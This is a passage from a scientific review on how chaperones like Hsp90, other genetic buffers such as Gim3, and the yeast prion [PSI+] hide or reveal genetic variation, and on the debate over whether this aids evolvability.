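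In a follow-up experiment, Zheng, Guo and Wagner (2020), *Selection enhances protein evolvability by increasing mutational robustness and foldability*, varied the strength of selection for yellow fluorescence before selecting for green. Green fluorescence evolved fastest after strong selection for yellow, even though weak selection lets more kinds of mutation survive. Strong selection had favoured mutations that help the protein fold and tolerate further changes. Some of the benefit in the 2019 experiment could likewise have come from stabilizing mutations that selection favoured, not only from neutral ones that accumulated by chance.

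More genetic diversity does not always speed adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews an experiment in which *E. coli* carried either one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene. Populations with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently evolve a new colour faster, often because one copy stopped working before it acquired a new function.

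### From molecules to whole organisms

In both molecular experiments, selection acted on a single property. A ribozyme in a tube only has to react with its substrate, whereas a change to an animal's gene may affect several organs, as well as growth and fertility. Even within one molecule, mutations can have side effects. Hayden and Wagner (2012), in *Environmental Change Exposes Beneficial Epistatic Interactions in a Catalytic RNA*, found that the mutations they studied improved the ribozyme's activity but made its structure less stable. That loss of stability might do more harm in a cell than in a test tube.

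Mutations may also interact differently in whole genomes than in single molecules. Hidden variation is most useful when a new trait needs a combination of mutations that are harmful separately. Lee and Marx point out that such interactions are common within single molecules, whereas helpful mutations in different genes usually alter only the size of each other's benefit. If each mutation is helpful by itself, selection can assemble the combination one step at a time, and hidden variation matters less. Sexual reproduction can also separate mutations in different genes in every generation, whereas the ribozyme procedure copied each molecule whole and so kept successful combinations together.

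Some evidence suggests that hidden mutations made new functions possible in nature. Lee and Marx cite researchers who reconstructed ancient versions of a family of hormone receptors, the proteins that detect hormones. More than 400 million years ago, mutations that did not change a receptor's activity by themselves allowed later ones to change which hormone it recognized. When the researchers searched for other mutations that could have had the same effect, they found only the one that had occurred. However, they tested only mutations that would work with the particular changes that followed, and different early mutations might have led to a new receptor through other later changes.

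## Experiments that disable Hsp90 and other chaperones

Heat and ether disturb a developing fly in many ways at once, so Waddington could not tell from his experiments what had kept the variation hidden. In 1998 Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist proposed a specific protein, Hsp90. They called it a capacitor, meaning a gene or protein that hides the effects of variation elsewhere in the genome until its own activity falls. Researchers have since found that disabling Hsp90 reveals heritable differences in many species. It is much less certain that Hsp90 protects organisms against mutation in general.

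### How Hsp90 works and how stress could divert it

A newly made protein is a chain that has to fold into the right shape before it can work. Chaperones are proteins that help others fold. Hsp90 is one of the most abundant, making up about 2% of the protein in a cell (van Oosten-Hawle, 2023, *Organismal Roles of Hsp90*). More than 300 proteins, called its clients, are known to rely on it. Many clients, such as hormone receptors and enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, carry signals inside the cell.

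Hsp90 molecules work in pairs. An open pair binds ATP, which cells use as fuel. The pair then closes, breaks down the ATP, releases the folded client protein and opens again. If a mutation makes a client slightly unstable, Hsp90 may still fold it well enough that the mutation has no visible effect.

Stress could remove this protection by occupying Hsp90 with other proteins. Heat causes many proteins to misfold, and these bind chaperones. van Oosten-Hawle describes how cells respond. Normally, Hsp90 and another chaperone, Hsp70, keep a protein called HSF1 inactive. When misfolded proteins draw the chaperones away, HSF1 moves to the nucleus and switches on the genes for more chaperones. Once there are enough, they bind HSF1 again. Any shortage should therefore be temporary, and variation would appear only if proteins misfolded faster than cells could make chaperones to handle them.

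Human cells provide some direct evidence of such a shortage. Karras, Yi and colleagues (2017), in *HSP90 Shapes the Consequences of Human Genetic Variation*, studied mutations that cause Fanconi anaemia, a rare inherited disease in which cells repair damaged DNA poorly. They found that Hsp90 kept some mutant versions of the repair protein FANCA working. According to Ball (2026), in *These ‘master’ proteins protect us from deadly mutations*, cells became more vulnerable to DNA-damaging chemicals at 39–40°C, a temperature typical of fever. The researchers concluded that the heat had used up the cells' spare Hsp90.

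A mutation in the Hsp90 gene could also lower its activity, but this is a less likely source of new adaptations. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich (2016), in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map*, note that wild flies carry alleles that reduce Hsp90, but that these are rare and very harmful.

### Flies, thale cress, yeast and cavefish

Rutherford and Lindquist crossed standard laboratory flies with flies that had a mutation in *Hsp83*, the fly gene for Hsp90. They used flies with one working copy because flies with two mutant copies die. Ball reports that about 1.7% of the offspring had at least one defect, such as missing eyes, a deformed abdomen, or misshapen legs or wings.

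The type of defect depended on the strain. For example, one strain tended to have abnormal eyes and another abnormal wings. These differences suggest that each strain carried its own hidden alleles, because all strains should have had a similar mix of defects if a lack of Hsp90 simply damaged development. Drugs that inhibit Hsp90 also produced strain-specific defects.

Selection could make these defects common. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) describes deformed-eye lines that began with one affected male and three or four unaffected females. The defect became frequent even though the original Hsp90 mutation disappeared, almost certainly because the mutation harmed its carriers. The threshold model of genetic assimilation predicts this result. Crossing an Hsp90 mutation back into the lines made the defect even more common.

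In 2002 Christine Queitsch, Todd Sangster and Lindquist reported similar results in thale cress. Seedlings treated with an Hsp90 inhibitor had altered leaves and seed leaves, and the abnormalities differed between lines. However, in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (2016), Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues point out that the inbred lines already showed the same abnormalities without the drug, though less often and more mildly. Plants of one inbred line are almost identical genetically, so differences among them come mainly from chance and the environment. The drug may therefore have made development less reliable within each line instead of revealing hidden differences between lines.

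In 2010, Daniel Jarosz and Lindquist extended the work to yeast by inhibiting Hsp90 in genetically diverse strains under many growth conditions. Tawfeeq and colleagues report that this substantially changed how well strains grew in particular conditions, sometimes improving growth and sometimes reducing it. At least some of the variation could therefore be useful.

The yeast experiments also showed that inhibiting Hsp90 can hide genetic differences. Among the offspring of a cross, inhibition hid differences about as often as it revealed them. Where inhibition hides a difference, Hsp90 normally acts as a potentiator, a gene or protein whose activity lets variation elsewhere have larger effects. For example, one yeast strain has a version of the gene *PDR8* that makes it resistant to deoxycholate, a bile salt, but only while Hsp90 is active. Inhibiting Hsp90 did not affect other traits that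 depend on *PDR8*, so Hsp90 probably acts through another, unidentified gene.

The cavefish *Astyanax mexicanus* comes closest to an example from natural evolution. Its cave populations have lost the eyes that its river populations still have. In *Cryptic Variation in Morphological Evolution* (2013), Rohner, Jarosz and colleagues inhibited Hsp90 in both forms. According to Gizmodo's *How the Cavefish Lost Its Eyes*, some treated river fish grew larger or smaller eyes than any seen in normal populations. Treated cavefish all developed smaller eye sockets and did not vary widely. Rohner inferred that selection in the caves had favoured small-eye alleles whose effects Hsp90 normally hides.

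Fish bred for smaller eyes also had offspring with smaller eyes. Cave water contains less salt than river water, and raising embryos in low-salt water widened the range of eye sizes, so entering a cave could have revealed hidden variation in eye size. The experiments show that eye loss could have begun this way, but cannot confirm it because the variation in the first fish to enter the caves is unknown and the researchers did not identify the alleles responsible.

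### Whether the released traits lower fitness

Most traits that appear when experimenters disable Hsp90 in animals look harmful. Carey and colleagues tested whether one of these traits, deformed eyes in flies, lowers fitness. They compared three lines selected for the defect with three related lines selected against it. At 25°C, 28–52% of flies in the first group had deformed eyes, compared with 0.4–1.1% in the second.

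The two groups did not differ significantly in hatching, survival to adulthood, number of offspring or lifespan. When the researchers raised flies from each line in crowded vials with ordinary flies, each group made up about 41–42% of the survivors. The researchers also created 1,432 recombinant lines carrying different combinations of the alleles. Lines with more deformed eyes did not have lower survival or fertility, and in two of the three sets they did slightly better.

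These tests could have missed some disadvantages. All the selected flies carried the mutation *white*, which impairs vision, so a deformed eye could do little further harm to their sight. Each group also had only three lines, so even a fairly large difference might not be statistically significant. In one experiment, females from the deformed-eye lines lived about 20 days on average and those from the other lines about 25, but this difference was not significant.

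The lines had also been under selection for 42 generations. Carey and colleagues argue that many different alleles can contribute to a deformed eye, so selection can replace the most harmful ones with milder ones. The experiment therefore suggests that a population can acquire an extreme trait without losing much fitness, but not that the variation was harmless when it first appeared. The researchers did not think the deformed eye would be useful in any environment.

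Disabling Hsp90 in red flour beetles produced a trait that did prove useful in one environment. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, injected male pupae with RNA that silences the Hsp90 gene. Two generations later, 32 of 757 adults (4.2%) had small eyes with about 75% fewer facets than normal. Feeding larvae an Hsp90 inhibitor produced the same trait in 5.1% of their offspring in one experiment, and in 0.6% and 1% of their grandchildren in two repeats.

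Under constant light, pairs with small eyes had an average of 24.3 offspring, a third more than the 18.3 of their normal-eyed siblings. Under a normal cycle of light and dark, the averages were similar, at 21.0 and 20.4. These beetles could encounter constant light in buildings where people store grain, but the experiment did not test whether small eyes spread there.

It is less clear that Hsp90 had been hiding the trait. Crosses indicated that a single recessive allele was responsible. All 32 affected beetles in the first experiment came from two of 15 families, in which 25.5% and 29.4% had small eyes. Two carriers of a recessive allele should produce about 25% affected offspring whether or not Hsp90 had been hiding its effect. The trait also persisted in descendants with normal Hsp90 activity, so beetles with two copies of the allele might have had small eyes before the experiment but been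 too rare to be noticed.

Sayed and colleagues suspect that inherited changes in how cells package DNA also contributed to the small eyes. Drugs that alter this packaging restored normal eyes in up to a third of the offspring of small-eyed beetles. If they are right, the trait does not depend only on a hidden allele.

### Whether low Hsp90 creates new mutations

Inhibiting Hsp90 can itself damage DNA. Tawfeeq and colleagues explain that it can increase point mutations, small insertions and deletions, and the activity of transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can move within the genome. Some of the traits in these experiments might therefore come from new mutations rather than hidden variation.

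One reply is that inhibitors and mild heat consistently produce the same traits, whereas random mutations should usually produce different ones each time.

Crossing small-eyed beetles from the RNA experiment with those from the drug experiment produced only small-eyed offspring, which indicates that both lines had alleles of the same gene. DNA sequencing then traced the trait in both lines to the same short region near *atonal*, a gene important for eye development. Independent insertions of transposable elements would be unlikely to hit the same place. An allele already present in the original population is a simpler explanation, whether or not Hsp90 had been masking its effect.

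Genetic mapping in yeast also supports a role for existing variation. Christopher Jakobson and colleagues identified many natural variants whose effects depended on Hsp90, most of them in DNA outside the protein-coding parts of genes. The strains already had these differences before anyone applied an inhibitor. New mutations may still explain individual cases, especially where a line descends from a single abnormal animal, but they probably don't explain the deformed fly eye, because Carey and colleagues linked it to 17 regions of the genome.

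### Testing Hsp90 with new mutations

Testing Hsp90 on existing genetic variants could make it look more protective than it is, because those variants have already survived natural selection. Hermisson and Wagner argue that stabilizing selection would leave mainly the variants whose effects Hsp90 happens to hide. Disabling Hsp90 would then release variation even if it had never reduced the effects of most new mutations.

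Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues tested this explanation with 94 mutation accumulation lines of baker's yeast, all descended from one ancestor. Each line had gone through about 2,062 generations, restarting 100 times from a single randomly chosen colony. Each acquired about four single-letter changes per genome, plus a larger number of changes in short repeated sequences.

The team treated the yeast with geldanamycin, an Hsp90 inhibitor, at a dose that barely slowed growth. They photographed hundreds of cells from each strain with and without the drug and measured 132 features, such as the position of the nucleus and the angle of the bud from which a daughter cell forms. They combined these features into 29 measures of cell shape. Because Hsp90 inhibition can make genetically identical cells more variable, they estimated the differences between strains separately from those within each strain.

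The drug significantly reduced the differences between the lines in seven of the 29 measures and did not significantly increase them in any, so Hsp90 did not behave like a general buffer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with natural strains and with the offspring of a cross between two very different strains.

| Yeast strains | Earlier exposure to selection | Differences between strains after Hsp90 inhibition |
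|---|---|---|
| 94 mutation accumulation lines | Very little | Tended to fall |
| 36 ale yeasts | Yes | Tended to rise |
| 24 strains from around the world | Yes | Tended to rise |
| 18 strains of a wild relative from English soil | Yes | Tended to rise |
| 18 strains derived from those soil yeasts, with one copy of each gene | Yes | Tended to rise |
| 78 offspring of a cross | Alleles yes, new combinations no | Tended to fall |

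The natural strains differ in far more genes than the mutation accumulation lines do, yet their cells were not much more varied in shape. This suggests that selection had removed many of the variants, or combinations of variants, that change cell shape when Hsp90 is active. The crossed strains carried alleles that had individually survived selection in nature, but in new combinations that had not been exposed to it. These strains responded like the mutation accumulation lines, which helps rule out the alternative explanation that the lines' ancestor was unusual.

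A side effect of the drug is also unlikely to explain the results. Radicicol, an Hsp90 inhibitor with a different structure, produced very similar responses in a sample of the lines (typical correlation 0.95). Responses were less similar when the cells grew for a different length of time (0.76). The lines with only one mutation in a protein-coding region also tended to become more alike under the drug, so the result does not depend on interactions among several such mutations.

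### Changes in rank and changes in spread

Most of the drug's effect on the mutation accumulation lines was to change their rank order, since mutations often had different effects under the drug. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues call this line crossing, because the strains' lines cross on a graph of their responses. They call it line spreading when the strains keep their order but move further apart or closer together. Only line spreading corresponds to buffering or potentiation.

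The table shows the difference in four imaginary strains. The numbers are deviations from the average bud angle, in degrees.

| Strain | Hsp90 active | Inhibited, ranks change | Inhibited, strains spread apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| B | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | −1 | 6 |
| Variance | 5 | 5 | 20 |

In the middle column of results, the drug changes every strain's value but only rearranges the values, so the variance stays at 5. In the last column, every strain's deviation from the mean doubles, so the variance rises fourfold. Only this increase in variance would suggest that Hsp90 had been buffering the differences between strains.

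Selection can turn the first pattern into the second. Suppose that strains more than 2 degrees from the average die out while Hsp90 is active. Only B and C survive, with a variance of 1. Inhibiting Hsp90 then moves them to −3 and 3, which raises their variance to 9 without changing their order. They look as if Hsp90 had buffered them, although it did not buffer the original four strains.

The full experimental result can arise in the same way. If A and D had started at −4 and 4, inhibiting Hsp90 would have lowered the variance among all four strains from 8.5 to 5, but would still have raised the variance between the two survivors ninefold.

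Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues conclude that biologists should not describe Hsp90 as an agent of genetic canalization. Schell and colleagues suggest calling it a "global modifier", because it changes the effects of many variants in several ways. Under both views, natural populations can still contain variation that Hsp90 hides, but the experiment changes the explanation for why this variation is so common.

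The result applies to the shape of yeast cells at one low dose of the drug. Hsp90 could still protect other traits, and it clearly reduces the effects of some individual mutations. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe a mutation in the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* that disrupts the gene *tbx-9*. About 70% of mutant embryos with low Hsp90 levels developed abnormally, while high levels greatly reduced the harm. Karras and colleagues examined more than 1,500 human disease mutations and found that those whose proteins bound Hsp90 more strongly tended to cause milder disease. These findings do not show what share of all new mutations Hsp90 buffers.

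### H2A.Z and the search for other buffers

Genes other than those for chaperones may also keep variation hidden. In cells with a nucleus, DNA winds around proteins called histones, and changes in this packaging affect which genes are active. When researchers deleted eight genes that regulate the packaging, one at a time, in two yeast species, the differences in gene activity between the species generally increased. Richardson and colleagues cite a screen in flies that found at least ten regions of the genome where losing one copy of a gene reveals hidden variation in wing shape.

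These studies also used variation that selection had already filtered. Three years before the similar study of Hsp90, Richardson and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the histone variant H2A.Z in mutation accumulation lines, which gather mutations under minimal selection. Deleting *HTZ1*, the gene for H2A.Z, changed the effects of many mutations but did not make those effects larger overall.

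Experiments on bacterial chaperones have given more support to buffering. Bacteria that had accumulated many mutations made more of the chaperones GroEL and DnaK. Extra GroEL improved their fitness but not that of their unmutated ancestors. In another experiment, extra GroEL allowed several enzymes in *Escherichia coli* to tolerate more new mutations. Natural selection had not acted on these mutations for long, so GroEL does seem to buffer some of them. But the experiments mostly raised the chaperone above its normal level, and the enzyme experiment tested only a few proteins.

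In *Genes involved in protein folding and chromatin organization buffer genetic variation*, Frickel and colleagues (2024) screened most of the yeast genome for buffers without choosing a candidate in advance. They used ultraviolet light to cause random mutations in thousands of strains, each lacking a different gene. If the missing gene was a buffer, the new mutations should have had larger effects on growth in that strain.

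A screen of 1.8 million mutated strains identified a small set of genes involved in protein folding or DNA packaging. Deleting these genes increased the effects of both new mutations and standing variation, and made some mutations beneficial. Losing a buffer gene also reduced standing variation, as expected if selection could now act on alleles that the gene had hidden. Because the screen used new mutations, selection's filtering of old variants cannot explain its main result.

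Only seven of the 63 yeast genes classified as chaperones showed significant buffering, so helping proteins to fold is not enough to make a gene a buffer. There is also no clear boundary between a buffer and any other gene that interacts with many mutations. Kevin Verstrepen, who leads the group, told Ball that the distinction is "a bit of an arbitrary cut-off".

### Gim3 and drug-resistant yeast

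A chaperone can also make new mutations useful. In 2005 Leah Cowen and Lindquist found that lowering Hsp90 activity reduced the number of fungal mutants that could resist the drug fluconazole. Hsp90 enabled resistance by supporting calcineurin, a protein that helps cells respond to the drug, rather than by folding the mutant proteins. Several resistance mutations worked only when that response was intact.

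In *Gim3 buffers and potentiates de novo mutations that affect fluconazole susceptibility in yeast*, Tawfeeq, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in Gim3, one of the strongest buffers from the genome-wide screen. Gim3 is part of a chaperone complex that stabilizes unfolded proteins and passes them to other chaperones. The team used a chemical to create about 100 random mutations per cell in yeast with and without the *GIM3* gene, then grew the cells on a high dose of fluconazole.

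Yeast with *GIM3* produced about four times as many surviving colonies as yeast without it. No yeast survived the drug without the chemical treatment that caused mutations, and deleting *GIM3* did not make unmutated yeast more sensitive to the drug. The difference therefore came from how Gim3 affected the new mutations.

The researchers then removed *GIM3* from 646 surviving mutants. On fluconazole, 519 of them (80%) grew worse than before. Most had not become resistant in the strict sense, which requires a higher dose to stop normal growth. Gim3 raised that dose in only three of 35 mutants that depended strongly on it. In nearly all 35, it increased tolerance, meaning slow growth at doses that would normally stop the yeast.

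About half of the strongly dependent mutants that the team sequenced had a change in *ERG3*. When fluconazole is present, the Erg3 protein helps make a toxic substance, so weakening Erg3 can help the cell survive. Two mutant versions of the protein broke down faster without Gim3, while normal Erg3 did not. This suggests that Gim3 stabilizes the mutant proteins. But this stabilization does not fully explain the tolerance, because without Gim3 one of the mutants made almost none of the toxic substance but became more sensitive to the drug.

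Gim3 did not help every mutant. The team also let 76 yeast populations evolve for about 35 generations at a lower dose of the drug and deleted *GIM3* from one descendant of each. At the higher dose, the deletion made 33 of these yeasts grow worse, made 15 grow better and did not significantly change the growth of the other 28. A gene that buffers mutations in a screen of overall growth can therefore potentiate many of the mutations that affect growth under a drug.

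No gene has yet been shown to be a general buffer, meaning one that reduces the effects of most new mutations across many traits. The genes from the yeast screen are the strongest candidates because they passed a test with new mutations, but that test measured only growth.

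## The yeast prion [PSI+]: laboratory tests, wild strains and the dispute over evolvability

Researchers have to disable a chaperone such as Hsp90 to find out what genetic variation it hides. In baker's yeast, the protein Sup35 occasionally becomes disabled without intervention, and the cell's descendants inherit the change although their DNA stays the same. Biologists call this inherited state [PSI+]. It is a prion, so the altered Sup35 converts newly made Sup35 to the same form. Biologists largely agree that [PSI+] exposes hidden genetic variation. They disagree about how often the exposed traits help yeast, and more sharply about whether yeast has kept the ability to form the prion because those traits help.

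### How the prion exposes hidden sequences

A ribosome makes a protein by reading a messenger RNA three letters at a time and adding one amino acid for each triplet, or codon. Three codons (UAA, UAG and UGA) mean stop. At a stop codon, Sup35 and a partner protein release the finished chain. As *On the Significance of the Terminal Location of Prion-Forming Regions* (2025) explains, only the C region of Sup35, from amino acid 254 to the end at 685, is essential for this task. The N and M regions before it have no fixed shape and allow the protein to become a prion.

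The prion forms when Sup35 molecules stack into a long filament. A molecule that joins the end of the filament adopts the fold of the molecules already in it. Filaments multiply when the chaperone Hsp104 and its helpers pull molecules out of them, which breaks them and creates new ends that can grow (Wickner, Edskes and colleagues, 2020, *How Do Yeast Cells Contend with Prions?*). When the cell divides, pieces usually pass to both daughter cells. Guanidine hydrochloride blocks Hsp104, so researchers use it to cure cells of the prion. Cured cells are called [psi−].

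A [PSI+] cell has less working Sup35, so its ribosomes more often run past a stop codon and continue to the next one. This readthrough adds a tail to the protein. Two strains may differ in the sequence that encodes the tail without differing in the normal protein. Because cells seldom translate these sequences, selection on them is weak and mutations accumulate there.

*Complex Adaptations Can Drive the Evolution of the Capacitor [PSI+]* (Griswold and Masel, 2009) uses typical readthrough rates of 0.3% without the prion and 1% with it. Sequences beyond stop codons are therefore sometimes translated even without the prion, which gives selection some chance to purge the worst of them.

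### Growth tests in laboratory strains

True and Lindquist (2000), in *A yeast prion provides a mechanism for genetic variation and phenotypic diversity*, measured how the prion affects growth. They grew two versions of each of seven laboratory strains, one with the prion and one cured of it, in more than 150 tests with different foods, salts, metals, poisons and temperatures.

The prion hardly affected growth on standard rich medium. In nearly half of the conditions, it substantially affected at least some strains, and in more than a quarter of these cases the effect was positive. The often-quoted figure of 25% is therefore a share of those cases, not of all the conditions.

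The effects depended on the strain. In slightly more acidic medium, the prion slowed the growth of one strain and sped up the growth of another. Its effects in lithium were similarly mixed. If the prion simply damaged cells, or made them hardier in general, the strains should have responded more alike. Their responses were more alike at 13°C, where five of the seven grew worse with the prion. Low temperature increases readthrough by itself, so cold and the prion may have acted together.

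Some strains may have reacted more strongly because their ribosomes read through more stop codons, and not only because of hidden alleles. Readthrough at UGA codons in a test gene ranged from 0.8% in one [PSI+] strain to 16% in another. Six of the seven strains also fall into two groups of three with shared ancestry, so the seven are not independent samples.

In 2004 True, Berlin and Lindquist tested three possible explanations for the variety of effects and found that every trait they examined involved readthrough. Many also depended on several genes, and some became independent of the prion when sexual reproduction reshuffled those genes. Byers and Jarosz (2014), in *Pernicious Pathogens or Expedient Elements of Inheritance*, note that a single round of meiosis, the cell division that produces spores, can be enough for this to happen. The threshold model of genetic assimilation can explain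 this, because some offspring inherit enough of the contributing alleles to show the trait without the prion.

Some of the exposed sequences lie within genes rather than beyond their ends. Fitzpatrick, O'Brien and colleagues (2011), in *Assessment of Inactivating Stop Codon Mutations in Forty Saccharomyces cerevisiae Strains*, sequenced one of True and Lindquist's seven strains and found 22 genes with a stop codon partway through, which normally cuts the protein short. Readthrough lets the cell make some full-length protein from such a gene. In another strain, [PSI+] cells were more resistant than prion-free cells to chemicals that damage the cell wall. When the researchers gave prion-free cells an intact copy of one interrupted gene, the cells gained part of that resistance.

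In a case like this, the prion partly restores the function of a broken gene. The difference between strains is still hidden variation, but the improvement is not evidence that untested sequences beyond stop codons are useful. Interrupted genes also occur outside laboratory strains. Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted 376 cases across 40 strains. However, the wild strains normally carry two copies of each gene, and an intact copy may compensate for a broken one.

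The prion can also expose lethal variation. *Prion-Dependent Lethality of sup35 Missense Mutations Is Caused by Low GTPase Activity* (2025) describes mutations in the C region of Sup35 that cells without the prion can survive. Some of these mutations are harmful or lethal in cells that have the prion.

### Stress and the rate of switching

A switch that exposes mostly harmful traits would do less damage if it operated mainly when yeast was already doing badly. *Prion Switching in Response to Environmental Stress* (Tyedmers, Madariaga and Lindquist, 2008) tested whether stress makes [PSI+] appear more often. Because [PSI+] appears in only one in a million to one in ten million cells under ordinary laboratory conditions, the researchers used a strain whose Sup35 carries a small insertion that makes it switch to the prion form more readily.

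Brief shocks had no significant effect on switching, but 12 to 24 hours of stress did. In 1 molar salt, neither growth nor switching changed. At 1.5 molar, cell numbers fell by half and switching rose fourfold. At 2 molar, cell numbers fell tenfold and switching rose about tenfold. The largest increase in switching under any stress was 60-fold. Across the different kinds of stress, switching was higher in more severe conditions.

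Stress could affect switching even if selection never tuned the switch. Tyedmers and colleagues point out that Sup35 tends to clump and that chaperones control this, so anything that disturbs protein folding should change the switching rate. Byers and Jarosz add that four of the stressful conditions did not increase switching in cells with ordinary Sup35. The evidence for a stress response is therefore weaker for these cells than for the altered strain.

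### When a gene for switching can spread

Griswold and Masel modelled competition between two alleles, one that allows cells to form the prion and one that prevents it. In their model, the prion is usually harmful, but the environment occasionally changes so that readthrough helps.

Selection can maintain the switching allele only if [PSI+] helps often enough to offset the copies lost in between. Suppose one cell in 100,000 switches to [PSI+] in each generation and the switched lineages eventually die out. The switching allele then loses about one copy in 100,000 per generation. As with the plasticity load, this loss hardly depends on how harmful the prion is. The ratio of switching to non-switching alleles halves in about 69,000 generations. If only one cell in a million switches, halving takes about 690,000 generations.

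Suppose that switched cells survive a crisis better, so the ratio rises tenfold. That single crisis would offset the losses of about 230,000 generations at the higher rate, or 2.3 million at the lower one. Rare benefits can therefore be enough, which agrees with the population models that Byers and Jarosz cite.

Switching also has to help more than mutation would. In a population of five million cells, the size Griswold and Masel used, 50 cells newly switch each generation at the higher rate and five at the lower. A mutation that destroys a particular stop codon arises about 1.3 times per billion copies of the gene, so with two copies per cell, a new mutant appears about once every 77 generations. That mutant makes far more of the lengthened protein than a [PSI+] cell does, and it doesn't read through the stop codons of thousands of other genes. If a longer version of one protein is all the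 yeast needs, a suitable mutant is probably present already or will appear soon, so the prion adds little.

The comparison changes if the yeast needs longer versions of two proteins at once. Both mutations would arise in the same cell in the same generation only about once in 30 billion generations. The real wait is shorter, because a cell line with one mutation can survive until it acquires the other. But a [PSI+] cell makes both longer proteins immediately. Its descendants can then multiply while they acquire the mutations one by one, and once they have both, they no longer need the prion. In Griswold and Masel's simulations, selection favoured the switching allele only if yeast sometimes needed such two-gene adaptations.

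Sex complicates the result. An allele that raises the mutation rate benefits only while it is inherited with the helpful mutations it causes, and recombination soon separates them. The traits that [PSI+] exposes can't separate from the prion, because they depend on it until mutations produce them without it. But the prion is in the cytoplasm, the material outside the nucleus, so a cell with the non-switching allele can acquire it by mating with a [PSI+] cell. Griswold and Masel call the non-switching allele a "cheater" because it can gain the prion's benefits in a crisis and avoid producing it at other times.

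Cheaters did not win in their simulations because unrelated yeast cells seldom mate. In the estimates they used, sex produces one offspring in 1,000, and only about 1% of those come from random mating, or about one in 100,000 of all offspring. By the time cheaters acquire the prion, the switching allele may already have become common along with the new adaptation. A similar switch might not evolve in species that always reproduce sexually.

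The result depends on how often yeast needs two changes that are useful only together. Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Natural Selection*, a commentary on True and Lindquist's experiments, doubted that such cases matter much. They argued that complex adaptations evolve through a series of changes, each exposed to natural selection separately, and that several random changes at once are unlikely to help. The fluorescent-protein experiments did reveal such combinations, but within one protein. The model requires them in two different genes, where Lee and Marx consider them less common. On this point, the evidence favours Partridge and Barton.

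### The case that [PSI+] is a disease

Reed Wickner, who identified [PSI+] as a prion in 1994, thinks it is a disease of yeast. The same Sup35 protein can form filaments with many different folds, called variants, each of which copies itself. Wickner and his colleagues report that most variants are toxic or even lethal, often because the filaments take up so much Sup35 that too little is left to end translation. Most laboratory studies use mild variants, but even cells with these are slow to resume growth after starvation.

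Cells also eliminate most new prions. Wickner, Hayashi and Edskes (2025), in *Anti‐Prion Systems in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, calculate that Hsp104, the Upf proteins (which help destroy faulty messenger RNA) and chaperones attached to the ribosome together make [PSI+] appear about 5,000 times less often. The usual switching rates therefore describe only the prions that survive. Hsp104 both spreads the prion and removes many of its variants. All these proteins have other tasks in the cell, so their effect on prions does not show that they evolved to fight prions.

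Lethal variants are less of a problem for the evolvability hypothesis than they might seem. In the calculation above, a lethal variant harms the switching allele about as much as a mildly harmful one, because the lineage disappears in either case. Lethality matters more in a crisis, because if nine out of ten new variants kill their hosts, only five of the 50 cells that switch in each generation are left to benefit.

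Wickner's main evidence is his group's survey of 70 wild strains, which found [PSI+] in none of them. Mating passes a prion to partners that lack it, so even a somewhat harmful prion should spread, and a helpful one should be common. The group compared [PSI+] with the 2-micron plasmid, a small circle of DNA that also spreads by mating. The plasmid slows yeast growth by 1% to 3%, yet more than half of the 70 strains carried it. Wickner and colleagues conclude that [PSI+] must do more harm than the plasmid. By contrast, [Het-s], a prion with a known function in the fungus *Podospora anserina*, occurs in 95% of wild strains.

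### A larger survey and the argument over costs

In 2012 Randal Halfmann and colleagues published *Prions are a common mechanism for phenotypic inheritance in wild yeasts*, a survey of about 700 wild strains. March, King and Shorter (2016), in *Prion-like domains as epigenetic regulators, scaffolds for subcellular organization*, report that 10 of 690 strains in that survey, or 1.4%, had Sup35 prions. If that is the true frequency, a sample of 70 strains would include no strains with the prion about 36% of the time, so the two surveys are compatible. Both indicate that the prion is rare.

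Even the 10 strains may not all carry the prion. *The [PSI+] Prion Exists as a Dynamic Cloud of Variants* (2013) reports a re-examination of nine of them using fluorescently tagged Sup35, which normally appears as bright dots in [PSI+] cells. Three strains had no obvious dots, three had smaller dots than a laboratory [PSI+] strain, two were unclear and one looked comparable. The smaller dots might come from a different variant of the prion, but the three strains without obvious dots may not carry it at all.

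According to Son (2025), in *Yeast Prions*, Halfmann and colleagues also found 255 strains whose growth changed after treatment with guanidine. They attributed many of these changes to other prions. Guanidine can also produce mutants with defective mitochondria, so a change in growth alone does not prove that a strain had a prion.

A low frequency shows that the prion is not beneficial most of the time, which supporters of the evolvability hypothesis accept. How harmful it is depends on rates that are poorly known. While the prion is rare and its frequency is steady, the gains from mating and new switching must balance the losses from slower growth and spontaneous curing. So, approximately,

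harm = rate of mating − rate of loss + (rate of switching ÷ frequency).

The table assumes that one cell in 100,000 switches per generation and that 1% of cells have the prion.

| Mating with unrelated cells, per generation | Spontaneous loss, per generation | Implied average effect of the prion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% harm |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% harm |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.9% benefit |

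The top row is close to the harm of about 1% that some published models imply. Byers and Jarosz point out that a lower mating rate and faster loss would turn this into a benefit of about 1%, as in the bottom row. But the bottom row assumes much faster loss than the laboratory limit of 0.02% per division that Griswold and Masel cite. Loss could be faster in nature, where brief warm spells may cure cells of the prion, though this would have to happen often. The middle row seems easier to defend than the bottom one. The mating rate also affects the spread of a switching allele, because frequent mating would let cheaters acquire the prion sooner.

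### Benefits that other laboratories did not find

Byers and Jarosz report that about half the traits prions produced in wild strains were beneficial in the conditions tested, twice the share in laboratory strains. For example, [PSI+] made one wine strain more resistant to acid and to the antifungal drug fluconazole, and made a strain from grapes resistant to agents that damage DNA. Halfmann and colleagues reshuffled the genes of one strain by meiosis and obtained offspring that kept a beneficial trait without the prion.

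However, March and colleagues note that another study failed to reproduce several of the benefits in wild strains. Wickner and colleagues describe the benefits reported in both 2000 and 2012 as not reproducible.

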